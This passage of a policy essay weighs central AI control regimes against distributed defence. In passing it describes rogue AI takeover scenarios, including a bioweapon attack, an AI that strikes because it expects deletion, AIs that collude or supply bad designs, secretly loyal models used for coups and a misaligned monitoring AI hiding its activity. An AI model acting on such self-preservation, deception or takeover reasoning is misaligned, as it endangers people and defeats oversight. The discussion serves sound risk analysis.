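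Christiano also objects that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could use that power to dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Getting governments to restrict AI by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. This is a strong reason not to prefer the pivotal act, which requires solving an alignment problem that Yudkowsky says humanity is not on course to solve in time.

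*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term does not specify what form the defence would take, but it keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that the defenders have an aligned AI capable enough to be useful.

### A collective act

If AI improves gradually, a pivotal act becomes harder to carry out. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, fears that this leaves the world without protection even if alignment succeeds. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders but to be unable to build nanobots that melt GPUs. To stop rivals, an owner would have to hack and sabotage their projects, then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

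More and more people would then control AGIs capable of improving themselves. Herd worries that eventually someone will order an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

One commenter sees a contradiction here, arguing that the first attack is decisive only if the attacker can win and keep others from building a rival AI, which would make a pivotal act feasible. A respondent concedes that such an act could succeed but expects it to be difficult and bloody, and warns that the worst actor might carry it out. Another commenter doubts that attack has such a large advantage outside biotechnology.

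Herd places some hope in a collective pivotal act. If only a few groups had AGI and their values were similar, they could jointly prevent anyone else from getting it. He also considers universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners, possibly using encryption to protect privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. After discussing the post with readers, he concluded that a handful of AGIs under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. His remaining hope is that the first people to have AGI will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with their AGIs using as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support.

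A collective act would remove the danger of a single company or state ruling alone. But everyone outside the group would still have to obey it, and Herd's version would need lasting enforcement. In practice, it would be close to central control by a few powers.

### MIRI's turn to an international agreement

MIRI now seeks to stop AI development through governments. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that in 2023 the institute adopted the aim of increasing the chance of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon writes that alignment research is very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction, but that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective is to persuade the major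 powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI has since drafted an agreement based largely on controlling AI chips.

The change is consistent with *AGI Ruin*. If nobody can align a powerful AI in time, nobody can safely use one for a pivotal act. MIRI still believes that dangerous development must stop everywhere, but it now wants governments to stop it before anyone builds the AI that a pivotal act would require.

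A related unilateral strategy is for one state to win the race to superintelligence. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued against this in a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Bensinger wants the United States to lead an international alliance to halt progress toward superintelligence instead of racing to build it. Barnett and Scher (2025) considered a "US National Project" as one possible strategy and counted misalignment and war among its risks. A state that won the race and used its lead to shut down every other project would be carrying out a pivotal act.

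## The case for distributed defence

Advocates of distributed defence want to make computers, buildings, supply chains and public debate so hard to attack that the world could survive dangerous AI, whoever built it. Unlike preventive policing, this wouldn't require anyone to identify every attacker in advance. If this worked, no state would need to race to build powerful AI first, so that it could shut down everyone else's, and gamble on keeping its own system under control.

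### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known version of the idea comes from *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted more enthusiasm for technology in general. Buterin agrees that delaying technology does great harm, but he thinks people should choose which kinds to speed up.

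Buterin calls his philosophy d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). "Differential" means putting protective technologies first, as in Bostrom's differential technological development. "Decentralized and democratic" means that the defences shouldn't work by handing more power to a central authority.

Buterin divides physical defences into those against large threats, such as missiles, and those against small ones, such as viruses. He divides digital defences by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a hacker who empties a stranger's account is in the wrong, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

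| Category | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Satellite internet | A dish connects directly to satellites, so its owner stays online when an attacker cuts cables or destroys phone masts |
| Biological defence | Far-UVC lamps | Ultraviolet light disables germs in the air, so an infected person infects fewer others |
| Cyber defence | Sandboxing in web browsers | An application running in the browser can't read arbitrary files on the computer, which limits what a malicious one can do |
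| Information defence | Community Notes, on the social network X | An algorithm displays the corrections that users across the political spectrum approve, so one faction can't easily push its own through |

None of these examples depends on knowing in advance who will attack, but not all of them are decentralized. Private companies run, and could switch off, Community Notes and Starlink, the satellite service that has kept Ukraine online during the war.

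Buterin thinks decentralization is easier to sustain where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland can leave much of its government to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. Better defences would therefore protect free societies as well as lives, and people would have less reason to accept a powerful protector.

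Buterin cites the recovery of the ozone layer and the decline of air pollution since London's Great Smog of 1952 as evidence that societies can repair the harm technology causes. Critics reply that people had decades to respond to these problems but might get no second chance with a rogue AI. The ozone layer is also an awkward example for distributed defence, because Buterin credits its recovery to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the harmful chemicals.

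### When both sides have powerful AI

A superintelligent AI might evade such defences. It does so in one branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray, after which drones kill the few survivors.

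In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that only the attacker gets much stronger in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet its humans have hardly improved their defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

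By his rough estimate, cleaner air might reduce transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by three, and a general boost to respiratory immunity by 1.5. Together, these would reduce it 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles from spreading.

Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would be just enough to stop a measles outbreak from growing. Textbooks usually say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and dividing by 18 brings this to between 0.7 and 1. Dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would still spread. The three factors are also guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone adopts all the measures. Buterin expects better technology to do more, and most pathogens are less contagious than measles, but someone designing a weapon could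 try to make one that is more contagious.

Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even for a well-defended population. But he thinks defences could deter such a war even if they weren't good enough to win it, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and may not attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

This deterrent wouldn't work on every AI. otto.barten and Martin point out that an AI that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of victory to certain defeat. Such an AI might have to act early, though, while it was still roughly as capable as people or less so, when ordinary defences have the best chance against it. They also describe a slower threat, in which an AI makes itself indispensable to the economy and the armed forces before it strikes. Filters and secure software would do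 little to prevent this, since people would have given the AI its position voluntarily.

Buterin names three conditions that his defences depend on:

- Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them.
- The AI must not be able to disable every country's or city's defences at once by hacking.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

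To meet the condition about information, he proposes giving people loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent analyst on their side. He admits that universal adoption would be very difficult within a few years, but thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers may be enough. Critics worry that this contest favours the attacker. A developer can train an AI to manipulate people by rewarding it whenever they comply, but specifying what counts as protecting someone's judgement is much harder.

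Another problem is that the leading AIs in the scenario have joined forces by the time they attack, so people would be relying on their enemies to design their defences. Those AIs could supply bad designs, or none. Buterin replies that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and considers a race for dominance dangerous. But he doesn't conclude that speeding up frontier AI is good as long as the results are open source. His case depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best staying small, which Bengio doubts.

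### Resilience without superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical about AI but recommend a similar policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people and institutions had to adapt. They propose building resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of relying on keeping AI in few hands.

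Narayanan and Kapoor put most of the defence where attacks arrive, partly because an AI model often lacks the context to detect misuse. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter has a better chance of detecting fraud because it can check the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation, or limiting who has dangerous capabilities, would be hard to enforce as models get cheaper, and would make society depend on a few suppliers whose failure could affect everyone.

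If AI does spread slowly, defenders have more time to prepare. But hospitals and water companies may also be slow to adopt AI to protect themselves, while a criminal can misuse a new model as soon as it is available. Slow adoption helps defence only if attackers are slow too, or if defenders install the most important protections first.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides these measures into three kinds. A society can *avoid* a harmful use of AI by making it less likely, *defend* against it so that an attempt does no damage, or *remedy* the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues present such adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself, and expect it to become more important as those controls get harder to maintain.

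### How a defended society might meet a cyberattack

Suppose 10,000 water utilities use the same program to control their pumps, and the program contains a flaw that would let an attacker take over. A rogue AI is searching for flaws like this one.

The first step is avoidance. For example, a company that hosts AI models can refuse to help write attack software and ban customers who keep asking. This stops some human attackers, but not an AI running on stolen servers outside the company's control.

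Each time the pump program's code changes, its developer can search the new version for flaws with an AI tool and fix them before any utility installs it. Buterin expects this to become normal once good bug-finding AI is openly available. For the most critical parts, the developer can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. But a proof can't catch errors in the specification, and Buterin concedes that human intentions are hard to specify.

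If the flaw survives these checks, the rogue AI and the defenders race to find it. Even if the defenders win and use AI to write a patch, every utility must still install it. AI can shorten the search from months to hours and still not help a small utility with one technician update its pumps any sooner. Meanwhile, the patch may show attackers where the flaw was. If half the remaining utilities install the patch each week, 625 of the 10,000 are still vulnerable after four weeks.

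Some of those 625 may have put the pump controls in a sandbox, so that breaking into the office computers isn't enough to reach them. At the rest, operators have to switch to manual control, restore their systems from clean backups, and tell other utilities how the attacker got in. Most customers keep their water. The rogue AI may still have found a few computers on which to run copies of itself, because defences that keep essential services working don't necessarily keep an intruder off every computer.

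Buterin thinks that cybersecurity strongly favours defence in the long run, and admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. In *My techno-optimism*, he observes that anyone who could hack users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has stayed safe for over a decade. This is good evidence that people can protect valuable systems against human attackers when they have a strong incentive. In 2025 he also cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weaker evidence, because it comes from an AI-generated survey and covers only software written with the best security techniques. The total number of bugs can still rise if people write more code. Buterin accepts that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many flaws in the short term.

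### The critics' case

The most serious critics support better defences but argue that these can't replace restrictions on the most powerful AI. They say advanced AI might design many cheap weapons, and defences would have to work against all of them. Clean indoor air wouldn't stop a swarm of insect-sized drones. It also might not stop mirror life, organisms that are built from mirror images of natural molecules and that human immune systems might not recognize. Some weapons may have no affordable defence, and others may require defences that only a huge central programme could build.

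The critics still see some value in hardening, because each new defence makes it safe to release more capable AI. If people could protect themselves against mirror life but not the drones, they could safely share an AI that could design only mirror life.

Defenders can answer that one protection often works against many weapons. An air filter, for example, can remove a virus that didn't exist when the filter was installed. Buterin concedes that his biological measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. He argues that neither would give an attacker the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he doesn't say how. His reply reduces the number of weapons that defenders have to worry about, but it doesn't show that they can defend against the rest.

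Defenders might instead bargain with potential attackers, as nuclear powers do when they threaten to retaliate. The critics think this works only while there are few powerful actors. As more people get access to such weapons, some will be terrorists who don't fear retaliation, and even rational actors will sometimes misjudge one another or fail to reach an agreement. Buterin's approach largely avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on threats. He wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves", and armour works equally well against an attacker who is willing to die. But if bargaining fails, defenders have to rely more on hardening.

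Governments could also control the materials and equipment that weapons require, as they do with uranium. The critics expect AI to make weapons cheaper as well as more destructive, so these controls might have to be very intrusive. If preventing mirror life meant monitoring every biology laboratory and finding any hidden ones, restricting access to the AI that could design it might take less policing.

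Whether restricting materials works better than restricting AI depends on how scarce the materials are, as in Bostrom's contrast between uranium and glass. If they come from a few suppliers, inspecting those suppliers is easier than policing AI, and it also stops attackers who don't use AI. If they are commonplace, critics of distributed defence are probably right to focus on AI instead, at least until AI becomes cheap enough to build anywhere. Defenders of the distributed approach can then reply that AI, like the materials, has become hard to restrict because its inputs are widespread.

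Critics also argue that it is risky to rely on defences that people haven't yet built, because nobody can recall model weights after their release, whereas a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. They add that even a good defence takes time to manufacture and install, and that at least during that time, somebody must limit access to AI that can overcome the existing defences.

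Supporters of distributed defence can reply that defenders need good AI to prepare, and that restricting AI carries its own risk that may be irreversible, since whoever controls the restricted systems might never give up that power. But some delay is still needed before releasing a model that could make a weapon nobody can yet stop. Defenders could keep the delay short by getting the model before the public does and using that time, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. The remaining disagreement is about how long the restrictions should last and who should impose them.

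### Liability and a soft pause

Buterin has partly conceded this point to his critics. In *d/acc*, he writes that the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people who expect AGI in about three years and superintelligence another three years after that. They argued that society couldn't build all his defences in that time, so it would also have to slow down the most dangerous work. He therefore described two policies he would support if the risk is high and time is short.

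Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which would let the victims of an AI system sue those responsible. Making users liable would encourage them to choose AI that follows their instructions, but some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He suggests extending liability to anyone whose equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. Water utilities, for example, would then have a financial reason to patch their systems promptly. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't deal with armed forces and others above the law, whom he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. It also has limited force against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

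If Vitalik Buterin became convinced that liability rules were too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare. One method would be to register industrial AI hardware and verify its location. A more advanced method would build a trusted chip into new industrial hardware. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every device, so the three bodies couldn't keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's.

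Buterin's plan to cut computing power would exempt consumer hardware, so it wouldn't require putting spy chips in laptops or coercing small countries. He thinks a cut of 90 to 99% could be enough to decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle with a runaway AI. The regulated hardware would have to go online every week, which would also discourage governments from extending the scheme to ordinary computers.

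The soft pause is a narrow form of central control. The three bodies together could decide whether industrial-scale AI ran anywhere in the world, but not who ran it. Since all three must sign, any one could stop everyone by withholding its signature, whether out of caution, under political pressure or because its signing key was hacked. The scheme would not restrict hardware built without the trusted chips, so it would need years of preparation before anyone could use it.

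Buterin calls both policies temporary stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. A pause is useful only if people spend it building defences that will still work when powerful AI runs on a laptop. Seth Herd, commenting on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, considers Buterin's defences a stopgap too. He thinks they could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. He therefore expects them to improve safety for months or years, but thinks that time might be crucial.

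### Open AI that nobody can copy

Buterin wants defenders to have good AI, but he doesn't claim that everyone should have the most powerful systems. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further and argues that an open, decentralized network should develop AGI. Through his project SingularityNET, he is trying to build what he calls a beneficial global AI brain, which would run on many people's machines and belong to everyone.

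In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel admits that this plan has a weak point. Someone could "fork" the network by copying part of it, replacing its beneficial goals with selfish or destructive ones, and running the copy separately. He proposes a technical solution to this danger, though he still considers centralized control much worse.

Goertzel proposes making the network's most dangerous abilities impossible to copy from any one place. A reasoning system must constantly choose its next step from many possibilities, and he thinks the skill of choosing well across many subjects is its most valuable part. He would divide the component that makes these choices into encrypted shares and store them on many machines. The machines would jointly calculate the next step using secure multiparty computation, a method that lets them combine their shares without revealing them to one another.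 An attacker who captured a few machines would get only fragments. Even if the whole network were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, no part that someone could steal would be.

Goertzel lists several ways this could fail. An attacker could study the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation. Someone could create enough fake participants to control the machines that must cooperate, or one carelessly written log file could reveal the protected component. The protection would also be incomplete until the network had learned much worth dividing up. Even if nobody could copy the system, the people authorized to use it could still use it for harm, so it would need good decentralized governance as well as good encryption.

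The proposal would make AGI safer to share by preventing people from having a complete copy. Low-risk requests would need little or no approval, but the most dangerous ones might need the cooperation of enough reputable machines from each relevant field, along with independent validators and a governing group. The proposal is at an early stage, and Goertzel says much of the mathematics remains to be done. It also does nothing about ordinary open models, whose complete weights anyone can download and modify.

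## The case that central control is the greater danger

Many supporters of distributed defence accept the dangers of spreading powerful AI because they are more afraid of a central body able to stop every dangerous system. They make four main arguments. The people who control such a body may use it to stay in power. With AI, they may no longer need anyone else's cooperation. One mistake, or one misaligned AI running the body, could compromise everything at once. And a global regime would have no outside rival to correct it.

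### Abuse

An authority that enforced limits on AI would know where the world's AI chips were, what each large data centre was running and who could do advanced research. It could use that knowledge for other purposes. An official who licenses training runs can refuse a company because it supports the opposition, and an inspector who interviews researchers about their work can also ask about their politics.

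Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire. He thinks these measures would concentrate power and might undo some of what societies gained in the Enlightenment. He prefers openness and broad consultation, with policies that can change as people learn more. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues from history that the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology itself. But history is an uncertain guide to AI, because earlier technologies couldn't pursue goals against their owners' wishes.

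The people who build the controls may be sincere. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement comes to believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. He worries that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade countries to form a world government, which might later become totalitarian.

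Caplan concedes that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he thinks people underrate moderation and inaction. He writes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved. This comparison has limited force for rogue AI, because a government that neglects poverty can change its policy later but may be unable to recover if it waits until a dangerous system has escaped.

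MIRI answers that an unregulated race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule than a treaty is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for the kind of regime Barnett describes. The United States and China would lead it, and it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They admit that governments could misuse the treaty's centralized infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. But without a treaty, they expect that a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control the system if it were aligned.

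This is a good answer to anyone who compares the treaty with the freedoms people have now, because a race might destroy those too. It is less effective against Buterin, who hopes that several developers of similar strength will keep one another in check. It is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's pessimism about alignment, which implies that the race would more likely end with nobody in control than with ten people in control. That pessimism strengthens MIRI's case for a treaty but weakens the claim that the race could lead to dictatorship.

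Supporters of a treaty can also separate control over what AI can do from control over what people decide. A body that could forbid large training runs, but had no advanced AI of its own, could stop a laboratory without being able to out-think or outfight anyone. Under the MIRI draft, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. But the separation might not last. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Whoever ran that project would have both kinds of control.

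### How safeguards held in one surveillance programme

Scher and colleagues would limit abuse by giving the authority narrow powers, dividing control among several states and making its work transparent. Courts and legislatures could supervise it, and a sunset clause could end its powers on a fixed date unless lawmakers renewed them. Buterin would also divide control over hardware, using chips that need signatures from three separate bodies.

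The US National Security Agency's collection of telephone records shows how several such safeguards performed together. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency began gathering bulk records of who Americans called, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first the programme ran on the president's authority alone. In 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, began approving it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had a sunset clause. Congressional committees received briefings, and analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism.

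In early 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935, about 11%, met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the system had never worked effectively. The court tightened its supervision for several months but let the collection continue. Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, although many members knew little about how the agency was using it.

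The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order to journalists. The other safeguards then began to work. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized the collection. The section expired at the start of June, and Congress passed a law ending bulk collection a day later.

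For seven years, a court, a legislature and a sunset clause all failed to stop the programme, largely because the judges depended on what the agency told them and most lawmakers were unable to ask about it. The sunset clause mattered only once voters knew what Congress was renewing. The case does not support the more extreme fear that a government would use such records to stay in power. The agency broke its rules, but nobody is known to have used the records for that purpose, and a free press and independent courts eventually ended the collection.

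MIRI's draft AI treaty would let the United States and China each gather their own information about the other's compliance, a safeguard that the telephone programme lacked. Neither would have to trust the other's reports, which should help to expose secret training runs. The safeguard would do less to protect citizens, since neither government has much reason to protest when the other mistreats its own researchers.

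### Rule without cooperative people

Courts and laws restrain a ruler partly because soldiers, police and officials may refuse orders that defy them. Repression has usually required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, a world authority would need about 45 million. If AI listened to recordings and picked out suspects, a much smaller staff could do the work, and the ruler would have fewer people to keep loyal.

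Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how this could help someone seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three mechanisms:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** As armed forces and ministries replace people with AI, a head of state could have the new systems obey him personally. Some human soldiers might balk at firing on a crowd, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all respond in the same way.
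- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its users. If the company then uses that model to build later ones, they may inherit the loyalty. An army could adopt them years afterwards without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the strongest model for themselves. They could run a huge number of copies to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons, while everyone who might resist them had only weaker AI.

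These mechanisms count against some kinds of central control much more than others. A regime that reserved powerful AI for an approved few would create exclusive access on purpose. A ban that also bound the authority itself would avoid this, and if it came early enough, armies would still need human soldiers. An unregulated race could produce all three mechanisms without any regulator. Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures that don't need a single world authority, such as training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the best systems.

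Someone who uses AI to seize power might not stay in charge for long. They have to trust the AI with the weapons, and can no longer call on human soldiers if it disobeys. A misaligned system could then take power from them.

### AI surveillance and companies that refuse

Governments have already sought to use AI for surveillance. In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of users with suspected links to the Chinese government who had asked for help planning systems to monitor social media. Neither report shows how well such systems work or how widely governments use them.

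OpenAI's bans show that a developer can sometimes refuse to help where an official once might have refused. In a 2026 dispute with the US government, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

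The courts have divided over this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a month later an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to block work the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

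Davidson and his co-authors recommend, as one defence, a model that refuses certain orders, but the appeals court's majority accepted built-in restrictions as grounds for excluding a supplier. A government could therefore remove this check by choosing a model that refuses less. The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, because a company that can decide what an army's software will do has power that no voter gave it. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's veto, but it doesn't establish that the Pentagon planned any mass surveillance.

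Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that filed briefs opposing the designation, objects to leaving the matter to either the company or the military. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he blames Congress for not passing privacy laws, which leaves people's protection from surveillance dependent on private contract talks between the two. A statute would bind every supplier, including those willing to help with surveillance.

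### A single point of failure

Even an honest central authority can make mistakes, and its mistakes affect every country. If it missed a new method that needed fewer chips, for example, it could set its training threshold too high, and every country would then permit the same dangerous runs. If countries set their own rules, some would probably choose lower thresholds, and others could see which rules worked. Caplan gives this as a general reason to keep governments competing with one another.

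Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are especially bad at noticing trouble, because people who report bad news risk seeming disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan also points out how quickly Stalin built an atomic bomb once he made it the overriding priority. Such regimes are less likely to foresee a disaster and sometimes better able to deal with one they take seriously. An authority created to prevent rogue AI would certainly take it seriously, but people might be too afraid to tell its leaders that their methods had stopped working.

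The authority would probably also use AI to analyse what its inspectors and sensors collected. If that AI were misaligned, it could hide its own activity and might be able to shut down everyone else's hardware, as could a rogue AI that broke into it. Independent defenders would not all fail this way unless they had the same weakness.

Whether dividing the work is safer depends on how much damage one failure can do. Suppose each monitoring system has a 10% chance of being compromised. With five independent systems, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.001% (0.1^5), but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Five separate inspectorates are therefore much safer than one if any of them can raise the alarm, but five AI systems that can each launch weapons are much more dangerous than one.

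This suggests dividing the power to detect and keeping the power to act under joint control. The MIRI draft partly does this, since the United States and China would verify compliance separately but govern through a shared Executive Council. Scher and colleagues would keep that council small so it could change the rules quickly. A small council can correct an outdated threshold sooner than a large one, but it has fewer members who might notice that the threshold is outdated.

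### A regime with no outside

Caplan argues that a world tyranny might not end, because it could avoid what brought down the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which had no serious internal opposition. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died and were succeeded by leaders less willing to accept the system's human toll. Suffering alone did not bring either regime down, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

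Caplan thinks those later leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from abroad, falls behind and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better society to envy and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

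Surveillance plays only a small part in this account. Caplan doubts that watching the public more closely would make a regime last longer, because the Soviet Union could already keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the real threat to a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, one of whom may eventually become leader. He therefore expects rulers to gain more from technologies that expose private doubts or keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI could expose those doubts if it learned to recognize disloyal officials from their messages and behaviour. It might also make succession easier, since a system trained to carry out a dictator's wishes need not retire or die.

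A stable totalitarian regime would be hard to establish. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, explains that the regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance and social change. No previous totalitarian state has come close, but 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI, autonomous weapons and better surveillance might make this possible.

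Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but they show that he thinks nearly all the danger comes from reducing the number of independent states.

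Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would remain separate, rival states, and either could withdraw. Caplan would still have two concerns. He thinks an agency with a narrow purpose can grow, and imagines a world environmental body that pressures reluctant countries to join and ends up running much of their domestic policy. He also warns that a few totalitarian states could sustain one another, as in Orwell's *1984*, because none would offer a better example. By his reasoning, the treaty is much safer as long as at least some of its members are free societies that people elsewhere can see.

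### Comparing the two risks

A simple comparison shows what the two camps have to estimate. A control regime is worth having if

reduction in rogue-AI risk > added risk of lasting tyranny × weight of tyranny

The weight is how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with a rogue-AI catastrophe. Someone who sets it at one half would accept two points of tyranny risk to remove one point of catastrophe risk. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

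| Effect of the regime | Catastrophe risk removed | Added tyranny risk × weight | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts catastrophe risk from 10% to 4% | 6 points | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points | Yes |
| Cuts it only from 10% to 8% | 2 points | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points | No |
| Cuts it from 10% to 8%, but also prevents a race that carried 3 points of tyranny risk | 2 points | (5 − 3) × 0.5 = 1 point | Yes |

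The more effective regime is worthwhile even if tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, since 6 is more than 5. It stops being worthwhile only if tyranny is more than 1.2 times as bad. Some people would go that high. Caplan, for example, suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The less effective regime is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 0.4 times as bad as catastrophe. A government that builds an intrusive system with large gaps could therefore leave people worse off than if it had built nothing, because they would face most of the danger of tyranny and get little protection.

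The last row shows why the argument about the race matters, since only the added risk of tyranny should count against the regime. If Scher and colleagues are right that the race threatens freedom more than the regime does, the added risk is negative, and the regime would pass even if it barely reduced the danger from rogue AI. The formula still leaves out ordinary harms, such as the delays a halt might cause in medical research.

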